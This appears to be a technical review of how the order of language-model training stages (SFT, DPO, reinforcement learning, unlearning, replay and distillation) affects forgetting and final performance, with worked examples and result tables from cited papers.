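In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, unlearning was slowest when the data had come last. Similarly, the most recent text had the more lasting effect in Lu and colleagues' swap experiment. However, the refusals in that experiment faded as a side effect of unrelated training, whereas Yu and colleagues were trying to remove the data.

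Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B provide the most interesting cases for claim 4. For each model, two of the fine-tuned versions made nearly identical predictions before unlearning, both on the data to be removed and on other training data, but diverged during unlearning. The comparison uses average probabilities, so the two versions could still have differed on individual prompts before unlearning.

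Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B with four random seeds. Runs with the same order agreed closely for the first few steps and then spread apart, which fits the idea that unlearning magnifies small differences of any kind.

A smaller test suggests that order can also affect how thorough unlearning is. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of responses to the same 40 prompts, in all six orders, and then unlearned one set. In the two orders that began with the targeted set, unlearning also made differently worded responses with the same meaning much less likely. In the other four, only the targeted wording became much less likely.

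### Can identical models respond differently to the same training?

Claim 4 is that models that went through the same stages in different orders respond alike to further training. The swap experiment and the unlearning experiments are both evidence against it. It's harder to say whether models that behave identically can still respond differently to further training, because no test covers every input.

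If a model's outputs are linear in its weights, the gradient depends on the weights only through the model's outputs on the training data. Suppose two orders of the same stages produce models with the same outputs on both the next stage's data and the test inputs. The next stage then gives both models the same updates, so they still agree on the test inputs afterward. Any hidden difference between them must involve inputs or probabilities that nobody tested.

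The two-weight example, with losses A = ½(θ1 − 1)² and B = ½(θ1 + θ2)², shows how this can happen. A model trained on A and then B ends at (0.5, −0.5), while a model trained only on B stays at (0, 0). Both have zero loss on B, so a test on B doesn't distinguish them, though a test on A would. Training both models on A next moves the first to (1, −0.5) and the second to (1, 0), where their squared errors on B are 0.25 and 1.

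Real networks aren't linear in their weights, so even complete agreement might not be enough, as in the earlier example of a model that multiplies its input by the product of two weights.

The experiments don't show which of these explanations applies to language models. Lu and colleagues compared benchmark scores, and Yu and colleagues compared average probabilities on two sets of prompts. A more detailed comparison might have revealed the difference in advance. But a developer who relies on the usual benchmarks has the same practical problem either way. Lu and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a model report what the model was trained on last along with its scores.

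### Why do some experiments find an effect and others don't?

Stages that train separate weights can't overwrite each other's changes, which probably explains most of Ye and colleagues' null result. Order also matters less when stages have similar aims, as in the consistency-training experiment. It had the clearest effects when stages used very different data, such as web text and safety text.

LoRA doesn't explain the small effects. Gautam et al. and Bhandari et al. used it and found little difference between final models, but Yu et al. also used it and found large differences after unlearning. Stage length may matter more. The stages in Bhandari et al. lasted at most a few hundred steps on HH-RLHF, while the multimodal stages had hundreds of billions of tokens.

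The timing of the test also matters. The experiments that found small effects tested each model as soon as its last stage ended. Lu and colleagues would have reported a null result too if they had stopped after SFT. We therefore don't know whether the two orders of consistency training, or of DPO, would have diverged in a later stage. Later divergence seems less likely with separate adapters. When Ye and colleagues froze the earlier adapters and added a stage of legal questions, the average score on the original tasks only fell from 65.5 to 65.4, but they don't report this test for both orders.

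These experiments all reorder stages whose data is fixed in advance. They don't show what happens when SFT and reinforcement learning are swapped, because the order then also changes the data the model generates for itself.

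## What changes when a stage learns from the model's own outputs?

When a stage learns from the model's own outputs, its objective depends partly on what the earlier stages did. In most of the experiments so far, someone could have written down every stage's loss before training began. That isn't always possible for reinforcement learning and DPO, which may use the current model as the reference policy, as a source of training data, or both. Swapping two stages can therefore change the losses themselves, leaving no fixed list to add up.

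### How an earlier stage changes a later objective

The reference policy has the more direct effect. The DPO loss on a pair of responses is low if the model favours the better response more strongly than the reference policy does. Suppose the model makes the better response three times as probable as the worse one, and β is 1. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, the loss is −log(3/4), or 0.29. With the same model and data, if the reference policy also favours the better response by three to one, the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

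*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a different reference policy depending on whether SFT or DPO comes first. DPO measures departure from the SFT model when SFT comes first, and from a model trained on the preferred responses when DPO comes first. The DPO loss is therefore a different function in each order, and so is any weighted sum that includes it.

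The reward averaged over every possible response is a fixed function of the model's weights, so it could be one term in a weighted sum. But training uses only a few sampled responses per prompt. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of responses and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If every response in the group fails, the model learns nothing from the reward. With eight responses per prompt, the chance of at least one correct answer is 8% if the model is right 1% of the time, and 94% if it is right 30% of the time. An earlier stage that raises accuracy from 1% to 30% therefore largely determines whether reinforcement learning can start improving the model.

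*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses SFT followed by reinforcement learning in a simple mathematical model. A task consists of T yes-or-no decisions, each correct with probability P. SFT gives feedback on every decision, but reinforcement learning gives a reward only if all T are correct, so it updates the weights with probability Pᵀ. With six decisions, that is 5% of attempts when P is 0.6 and 53% when P is 0.9. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with a long plateau, which SFT beforehand shortens. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in OLMo 2 1B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a version of the mathematical model where the weights have a fixed overall length, more SFT also lowered the error at which reinforcement learning levelled off.

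### Why the order of SFT and reinforcement learning matters

Suppose both stages use the same prompts, both run to their optimum, and the model can represent any distribution. Let q be the distribution of responses in the SFT data. The SFT loss has its minimum where the model reproduces q, whatever the model did before. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy by exp(r/β) and rescales. The two orders therefore give

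SFT, then reinforcement learning: π ∝ q · exp(r/β)

reinforcement learning, then SFT: π = q

For example, suppose answer 1 makes up 80% of the data and answer 2 makes up 20%, and the reward quadruples the weight of answer 2 relative to answer 1. SFT followed by reinforcement learning gives each answer a probability of 50%. The reverse order gives 80% and 20%, so the reward has no effect on the final probabilities.

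This rules out claim 3 for the idealised stages unless the reward is the same for every response in the data. It also rules out claim 2 for the order that ends with SFT, because the result minimises the SFT loss alone.

Claim 2 is closer to true for the usual order. Suppose a developer instead trains jointly on the SFT loss minus w times the average reward, where answer 2 gets a reward of 1 and answer 1 gets 0. Setting w to 1.2 gives the same 50–50 split as the sequence. But on a second prompt, where each answer makes up half the data, the sequence gives answer 2 a probability of 0.8. Joint training needs a w of 1.875 to match that, so no single weight works for both prompts. The mismatch is modest, though. With w at 1.5, joint training gives answer 2 probabilities of 0.57 and 0.77 on the two prompts, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 for the sequence.

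The sequence has an effective loss, KL(π ‖ q) − E[r]/β. The SFT loss is KL(q ‖ π) plus a constant, with the two distributions swapped. Both divergences are zero when π equals q, but they penalise departures from q differently, so the effective loss isn't a weighted sum of the stage losses.

*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai et al., 2026) uses the same formula to prove that reinforcement learning can't lower the SFT loss of a model that already matches the SFT data. In the two-answer example, the SFT loss rises from 0.50 to 0.69. The increase equals KL(q ‖ π), so it is positive whenever the reward distinguishes between responses in the data. The result isn't very surprising, because a model at the minimum of one loss can't lower that loss by training on another.

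Their other main theorem concerns SFT after reinforcement learning, which can lower the reward but doesn't always. For example, if reinforcement learning has brought a model to 31% correct answers and 90% of the SFT examples are correct, SFT will raise the reward. Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Reinforcement learning raised the SFT loss, and SFT lowered the reward. They conclude that developers should treat the two stages as one joint optimisation problem, but the theorems don't show that joint training would work better in practice.

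*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a related theorem about strategies instead of individual responses. Under this theorem, fully converged SFT leaves only the strategies that appear in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. This would make SFT more prone to forgetting, though in the paper's tests one SFT model beat the reinforcement learning models on a set of difficult science questions.

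Real SFT stages stop early and cover a limited set of prompts, so some effects of earlier reinforcement learning should survive. The formulas are better at predicting which stage will dominate than at predicting the final model.

### A proof for DPO followed by SFT

DPO and SFT can be combined in a joint loss, λ times the DPO loss plus (1 − λ) times the SFT loss, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets the compromise between them. Fernando and colleagues prove that, for some data and any such λ, DPO followed by equally long SFT leaves the joint loss at least a constant amount above its minimum once the stages are long enough, so running both stages longer does not close the gap.

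The proof uses a model with a single weight θ and one training example for each stage. Up to constants that don't matter here, the losses are

- DPO loss = log(1 + exp(θ/2 + 5))
- SFT loss = log(1 + exp(−θ/2))

DPO pushes θ down and SFT pushes it up. With equal weighting, the joint loss is lowest at θ = −5. After long stages of DPO and then SFT, θ ends at 0 or higher, where the joint loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum. Longer stages widen this gap, because the SFT loss keeps falling as θ rises, however large θ gets.

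The theorem proves only that a shortfall exists for some data. Fernando and colleagues chose two examples that conflict. If the SFT example favoured the other answer, both losses would push θ down and training in sequence would not cause this shortfall. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether ordinary datasets produce a shortfall, or how large it would be.

The example doesn't refute claim 2 either. Because the two losses pull the single parameter θ in opposite directions, every value of θ minimises their weighted sum for some λ. At θ = 0, that λ is about 0.33, and it shrinks towards zero as the stages get longer. So each sequence minimises a positive weighted sum, but not the one the developer chose, as in the earlier example with pulls towards 0 and 1. The proof also keeps the reference policy fixed, so it doesn't cover how an earlier stage can change the DPO loss.

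Fernando and colleagues then propose ALRIGHT, a method that chooses the loss at random before each step, using DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise, so the average step is a step on the joint loss. For models whose scores are linear in their weights, they prove that the gap to the best compromise shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T over T steps.

They tested the method on two language models, using human preference data for DPO and instructions answered by GPT-4 for SFT. On Pythia 1B, DPO followed by SFT gave models that favoured the SFT objective, even when the DPO stage was five times as long. On Llama 3 8B, they measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to one from the preference dataset:

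| Method | 25% DPO | 50% DPO | 75% DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Both losses at every step | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Random alternation (ALRIGHT) | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |

Alternating did about as well as computing both losses at every step, which took over 50% more time than sequential training in the Pythia tests. Scores on a broad knowledge test were much closer, between 72% and 76% for every method. The sequential win rates don't rise steadily with the share of DPO, which suggests some noise. But they are at least 18 points below those of the joint methods in every column, so the shortfall isn't limited to the contrived example.

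### Reinforcement learning before and after SFT

*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran SFT and reinforcement learning in both orders on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0% |
| SFT only | 47.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4% |
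| Reinforcement learning, then SFT with a KL penalty | 38.3% |

The idealised formulas favour the order that did better, but they don't explain the size of the gap. If the final SFT stage had only erased the effect of reinforcement learning, the model would have scored 47.3%, the same as with SFT alone. It scored ten points lower, so the earlier reinforcement learning must have made SFT less effective.

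Fu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning. After reinforcement learning, the model's output probabilities were concentrated on few options, so their entropy, a measure of spread, was low. SFT raised the entropy sharply as accuracy fell, and the entropy levelled off after about 90 steps. A longer or better-tuned SFT stage might have recovered more of the lost accuracy.

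Fu and colleagues report that their method, SRFT, which trains on SFT and reinforcement learning losses together, beats the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that this comparison was unfair because the SFT baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than in related work. Better settings raised the baseline's average score by 5.5 points. Several similar papers had weak baselines because of software bugs, one of which discarded most of the gradients in each SFT step.

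With these problems fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning (RL) averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with a reported 53.2% for SRFT. SRFT was still ahead on science and general knowledge, with 62.5% to 59.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B, SFT followed by RL scored 43.7%, and the best combined method scored 21.5%. Limozin and colleagues didn't rerun the reverse order, so the 15-point gap between Fu and colleagues' two orders may partly reflect the weak SFT settings.

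Fernando and colleagues found that combining the losses works better than training in sequence, but Limozin and colleagues found that it works worse. The difference probably comes from what they combined and what they measured. DPO and SFT both learn from fixed examples at every step, whereas reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed sometimes. On Llama, reinforcement learning after SFT started with a training reward of about 60%, while the combined methods started near zero and improved slowly. Fernando and colleagues also wanted a compromise between two objectives, while Limozin and colleagues mostly measured mathematical accuracy, which the final stage rewards.

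Reinforcement learning can also lose its effect when the next stage is on-policy distillation from a teacher model. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, used Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen3-14B, which scored 42.1% on their benchmarks, as the teacher. The student's accuracy after distillation depended on its preparation:

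| Preparation | Accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Brief SFT on the teacher's responses | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on the student | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the teacher | 42.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the student to 38.5% before distillation, but after distillation the student scored about the same as it would have without reinforcement learning. This fits the idealised picture, in which fully converged distillation produces a copy of the teacher whatever the student had learned. But a copy would score 42.1%, and the student scored well below that even though the distillation loss, which measures its distance from the teacher, kept falling. The brief SFT stage also had a lasting benefit, which the idealised picture doesn't predict. When the teacher received the reinforcement learning instead, distillation passed much of the gain on to the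 student.

### High SFT scores can mislead

Developers often choose the SFT model with the best score and then start reinforcement learning from it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of Llama 3 8B models, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. Repeating the SFT examples for up to eight passes gave higher scores than two passes, but worse results after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples also raised scores quickly and left less room for improvement.

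Two other measurements predicted the final result better. One was the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model starts to memorise. The other was Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. When Kang and colleagues varied the amount and repetition of SFT data, the rank correlation with final accuracy was 0.75 for ordinary accuracy on Llama, 0.94 for held-out loss and 0.95 for Pass@64.

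An example shows why Pass@64 helps. Suppose one model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first model has higher accuracy (50% versus 30%), but reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce on the problems it never solves. The second model sometimes solves each of them. A developer who chose the first model for its accuracy would probably end up with the worse final model.

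The best measurement may depend on what varies between the SFT stages. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT losses on logic puzzles. They found that Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, didn't always predict how the losses would rank after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss with the best score before reinforcement learning had the worst score after it.

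They blame a mismatch between the SFT data, which usually come from another model, and the responses the trained model will sample itself. Their remedy gives less weight to tokens that lead into text the model would be unlikely to write. On the puzzles, this raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3%.

*SignalReasoner* (2026) found a similar problem when training a small model on the mathematics of wireless signals. Held-out loss reached its lowest point partway through SFT and then rose slightly. Starting reinforcement learning from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one.

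These results seem to contradict Patel and colleagues' finding that more SFT improves the final result. But the student in their mathematical model sees fresh examples at every step, so it can't memorise them. It also always gives the same answer to the same input, so SFT can't reduce the variety of its attempts.

Acikgoz and colleagues provide the closest comparison between models with similar starting scores. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with either SFT or on-policy distillation, using the same teacher, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to every copy. The SFT copies started slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps of reinforcement learning, the distilled copies scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT copies between 33.4% and 36.8%. The two groups' entropies overlapped at the start, so entropy doesn't account for the difference.

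This is further evidence that models with matching scores can respond differently to further training. It doesn't settle claim 4 for models that behave identically, because Acikgoz and colleagues matched average accuracy, not individual answers. The copies in each group were also checkpoints from different points in training, so the ranges don't measure variation between independent runs.

### When the content of SFT hardly matters

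An earlier stage can be necessary even if most of what it teaches has no lasting effect on accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B on worked solutions to GSM8K problems after inserting errors such as wrong numbers or missing steps. They varied the type and position of the error, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the final answer was also wrong, producing 361 versions of the data. They then trained each model with the same reinforcement learning on the correct problems. The table shows how often at least one of two attempts was right.

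| SFT data | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions correct | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | About 60% |
| No SFT | – | 35.0% |

The worst corrupted version finished only 1.8 points below the correct one. Across all versions, accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with final accuracy, partly because the final scores varied so little.

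The KL-penalty formula helps explain this recovery. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, Misra and colleagues' β of 0.01 would multiply the relative weight of correct answers by e¹⁰⁰ at the optimum. Final accuracy would then be almost the same whether the SFT model was right 14% or 44% of the time. The real models stopped far short of that optimum, but the reward was evidently strong enough to outweigh the errors.

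SFT still mattered because it taught the model how to lay out a solution. Misra and colleagues also tried SFT on tiny sets of three-line examples that added random numbers. With eight of these, all wrong, the model reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, well above the result with thousands of correct solutions. They suggest that a long SFT stage on detailed solutions narrows what the model later tries. But eight correct three-line examples gave only 60.9%, and it's hard to see why wrong sums would be better, so results from such small sets may be noisy.

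*ACLArena* (2026) found a similar split between the roles of SFT and reinforcement learning in models that use search tools. Reinforcement learning without SFT made the models' output less likely to follow the required format. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in ability.

The recovery from corrupted data may be less complete than the accuracy figures suggest. In the KL-penalty formula, the reward changes the balance between right and wrong answers, but the reference policy still sets the relative probabilities of different correct solutions. Two models could therefore be equally accurate but reason differently because of their SFT data. Misra and colleagues measured only accuracy on GSM8K, the kind of problem the reward covered, so their result gives little reason to expect reinforcement learning on mathematics to remove bad habits that SFT taught in other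 areas.

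## How do developers keep later stages from undoing earlier ones?

Developers mostly reuse something from earlier stages in later ones, such as old training data, a KL penalty for departing from the previous model, or saved checkpoints that serve as teachers for distillation. Replaying old data comes closest to joint training because it adds the earlier loss itself to the new stage. Merging several reinforcement learning stages into one trains them jointly, but the rest of the pipeline stays sequential. KL penalties and distillation use saved models in place of the earlier losses, and averaging checkpoints doesn't minimise any loss.

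Much of the evidence comes from technical reports in which developers show that forgetting was a practical problem and describe what seemed to reduce it. But they seldom publish results for the same stages in a different order.

### Replaying earlier data

If a share p of a fine-tuning stage's data comes from pretraining, the stage minimises

(1 − p) · L_fine-tuning + p · L_pretraining

This is a weighted sum of the two stage losses, as claim 2 requires. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how large p must be to prevent forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text. They ran 1,500 fine-tunes of models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, using twelve kinds of text and values of p from 0 to 5%. They report that 1% was enough, and that it didn't noticeably raise the loss on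 the new text.

"Prevent" is a bit strong, judging by the formula they fitted to the results:

rise in pretraining loss = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Replay has the same effect in the formula as a larger model. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay is equivalent to a model 6.4 times as large and cuts the first term to about a quarter. With 1% replay, the first term falls to half for Wikipedia and to about 1/28 for a set of mathematics questions. The constant E, about 0.05, stays the same however much old data the developer replays.

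The two-weight example shows how such a small share can work. After training on A = ½(θ1 − 1)², a full stage on B = ½(θ1 + θ2)² ends at (0.5, −0.5). Including any positive share of A in that stage's loss moves the endpoint to the joint minimum, (1, −1), and the size of the share affects only how long this takes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining distance eventually halves every 36 steps if A makes up half of the loss, but only every 1,390 steps if A makes up 1%. A short stage with 1% replay would therefore still undo much of the training on A. If the two losses conflicted, the share would also determine the compromise between them.

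Replay isn't always so effective, as its small benefit in the multimodal experiment showed.

Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, keeping the total number of training steps fixed. When they mixed the best share of web text into the second stage, the models reached a loss on the new data that would have taken up to 1.87 times as much of that data without replay. Replay no longer helped with code when three quarters of the code was already in the first stage.

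In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, replaying public data that resembled the model's earlier training data raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque.

Training in separate stages is less effective partly because the optimiser restarts between them. Standard fine-tuning resets Adam's running averages and begins a new learning-rate schedule. When Kotha and Liang used a single schedule without a reset, the new data had the same effect as 2.8 to 9.9 times as much data under standard fine-tuning, even without replay. They recommend that developers release checkpoints from before the final fall in learning rate, so others can continue training this way.

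### Adding the pretraining loss to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, used a similar idea in reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls the method PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. It maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E_pretraining[log π(x)]

The first average, taken over the model's own responses, contains the reward and a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model. The second, taken over pretraining text, is the negative of the pretraining loss. OpenAI added the second because reinforcement learning had made the model worse on public language benchmarks. Adding this term made little difference to which responses human raters preferred.

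The PPO-ptx objective includes something from every stage. However, it replaces the SFT loss on the SFT data with a KL penalty toward the SFT model, which is a different function. PPO-ptx is therefore close to joint training, but it isn't quite a weighted sum of the three stage losses.

Several newer pipelines have weakened or dropped the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) removes it from reinforcement learning on reasoning so that the model improves faster. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varied the penalty's strength between domains and found that a weak penalty or none sometimes worked better for mathematics.

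Even where developers keep the penalty, it gives limited protection. Like elastic weight consolidation, it uses a saved summary in place of the old data, in this case the previous model's output probabilities. But training normally computes the penalty only on the current stage's prompts. When a model trains on mathematics, for example, the penalty doesn't directly discourage changes to how it answers medical questions.

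### One reinforcement learning stage or several?

For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek merged training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into a single reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek says this balanced the model's skills and avoided the forgetting that multi-stage training often causes. Before that stage, it had trained a separate specialist model for each domain and then trained the final model on the specialists' responses.

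Nvidia took the opposite approach at almost the same time. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning one domain at a time, without a KL penalty. They began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model trained on human preferences supplies the reward. The next stage rewarded the model for following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Later stages covered mathematics, programming and software repair. The table shows scores for their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

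| Benchmark | After SFT | After RLHF | After instruction following | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Open-ended answers (ArenaHard) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 |

Most of the drops in score are small, which supports their claim that later stages rarely undo earlier ones. The exception is instruction following, which fell 21 points during RLHF. They attribute this to overlapping prompts and to a reward for responses that people like, even when those responses break a strict rule.

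They explain the small losses partly by the model generating its own training data, so it keeps practising old behaviour that still earns a reward. That makes sense for skills the stages share, such as careful reasoning, but is less convincing for skills that never come up in the later stage, since a model solving mathematics problems gets little practice at creative writing.

They also tried running instruction following before RLHF, for a version of the model that can answer with or without written reasoning. They report "much worse results" but give no scores. Order therefore mattered for these two stages, whose rewards conflict. Leaving out instruction following before the mathematics stage, which has a different aim, made very little difference.

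Nvidia's next model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reversed the order, with instruction-following training first and RLHF later. With a new reward model, RLHF hardly affected instruction following, while instruction-following training still made open-ended answers worse. The paper concludes that the best order depends on the model's behaviour. The base model, SFT data and reward model had all changed too, so comparing the two pipelines doesn't isolate the effect of order.

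Nvidia's and DeepSeek's accounts are compatible. Nvidia saw serious forgetting when rewards conflicted, and retrained the damaged skill in a later stage. For its reasoning-only models, it also added the human-preference score to the instruction-following reward, so that stage combined some of the aims. DeepSeek put the conflicting aims into one stage from the start. A direct test would be to train the same model both ways with the same data and compute.

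Joint training can also cause interference. Yang and colleagues trained multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output together without any drop in benchmark scores. But adding other domains to a stage that trained on long documents made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

### Distilling earlier checkpoints

Both companies soon added or switched to on-policy distillation from teacher models, which can be specialists or checkpoints from earlier stages. *GLM-5* describes distillation from earlier checkpoints as the model's final training stage. Its developers found that successive reinforcement learning stages gradually degraded earlier skills, so they used the last checkpoint of each preceding stage as a teacher on prompts from that stage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training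 stage".

Yang and colleagues distilled from three teachers in the middle of their pipeline. The mathematics teacher was the original SFT checkpoint, because later training can shorten the model's reasoning and make it worse at mathematics. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher. Reinforcement learning reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

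The gain was larger on open-ended answers:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

These step counts exclude the teacher's own training, which included RLHF. Distillation looks like a fast way to restore or transfer a skill, but only once some checkpoint already has it.

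DeepSeek replaced its merged reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) argues that this avoids the performance loss that often follows mixed reinforcement learning or weight merging. Some developers still merge weights. The office-work model described earlier was merged from three specialists, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) mentions a merged reinforcement learning checkpoint.

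Reports from the second half of 2026 describe similar distillation stages. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve specialists, with distance from the teachers as the entire training objective. *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven and leaves out the original rewards and the KL penalty towards a reference policy.

### Is distillation a form of joint training?

In an idealised case, distilling from specialists is exactly the same as joint training on their rewards. The loss in *DeepSeek-V4* is

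Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose each specialist has reached the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength βᵢ. As shown earlier, the objective it maximised then equals a constant minus βᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ). Each term in the distillation loss is therefore that specialist's own loss divided by βᵢ, plus a constant. The sum is a positive weighted sum of the specialists' losses, so minimising it satisfies claim 2 for those stages.

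In the example with three answers, the two specialists give probabilities of (0.46, 0.46, 0.08) and (0.40, 0.20, 0.40). Distilling from both with equal weights gives about (0.47, 0.33, 0.19), which matches the result of joint training rather than that of sequential training.

Real specialists don't converge, and many train without a KL penalty. DeepSeek trained its specialists with SFT first and reinforcement learning second, and reversing those stages would change the teachers and therefore the final loss. In *GLM-5*, each teacher was trained after the previous one, so the order of the whole pipeline can still affect the result. Distillation gives the last stage a single loss, but that loss still depends on the order in which the teachers' training stages ran.

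Many pipelines also assign each prompt to only one teacher. *ACLArena* argues that averaging teachers across domains makes little sense, because a specialist in one kind of task gives no useful guidance on another. With one teacher per prompt, a large enough student could in principle match each teacher on that teacher's prompts.

Distilling in stages can still cause forgetting. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a stage of training on code lowered one logic score from 43.2 to 30.6. Replaying earlier prompts with the previous student as teacher raised the average score. Some of the apparent forgetting was only a change in answer format, because one benchmark's scoring program recognised answers only on a line with particular wording.

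### Behaviour outside the training prompts

A student can match its teachers on familiar tasks and still lose abilities that the distillation data doesn't cover. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained specialists on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled those specialists into copies of the same base model. Students with a single teacher averaged 97% of their teachers' scores on two easier benchmarks. The table shows the average change from the base model on three harder benchmarks.

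| Model | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Single specialists | −11.4 points |
| Students of single specialists | −8.6 points |
| Students of several specialists | −11.2 points |
| Mixed reinforcement learning on the same sets | −15.7 points |
| Students of the larger Qwen3-32B | −3.0 points |

Distillation from several specialists did better than mixed reinforcement learning, even though both would minimise the same kind of loss in the idealised case. This supports DeepSeek's choice of distillation, at least for small models and mathematics.

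The losses may look worse than they would on independently chosen benchmarks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as familiar only if every specialist kept more than 97% of the base model's score, so the harder group contains the benchmarks where at least one specialist had got worse. This selection can't fully explain the last row, though, because Qwen3-32B generally outperformed the base model and its students still got worse.

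Developers could reduce the problem with replay that preserved the base model's behaviour. This improved scores on five of eight unfamiliar benchmarks but slightly lowered them on familiar ones. Combining a stronger teacher with broader data removed the performance losses in the experiments. The coverage of the final stage therefore seems to matter as much as how well the student matches its teachers.

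These are still tests of ability, and a model's disposition can change without affecting its scores. *K2-Horizon* looked more directly at behaviour by following its largest model through terminal sessions at successive checkpoints. Loops of interrupt commands disappeared during SFT. Reinforcement learning changed the form of the remaining loops but not how often they occurred, so a simple count would have missed its effect. Similar tracking could cover honesty or responses to harmful requests, but it would show only when a behaviour changed. Testing whether the order of the stages caused the change would also require a run with the stages in another order.
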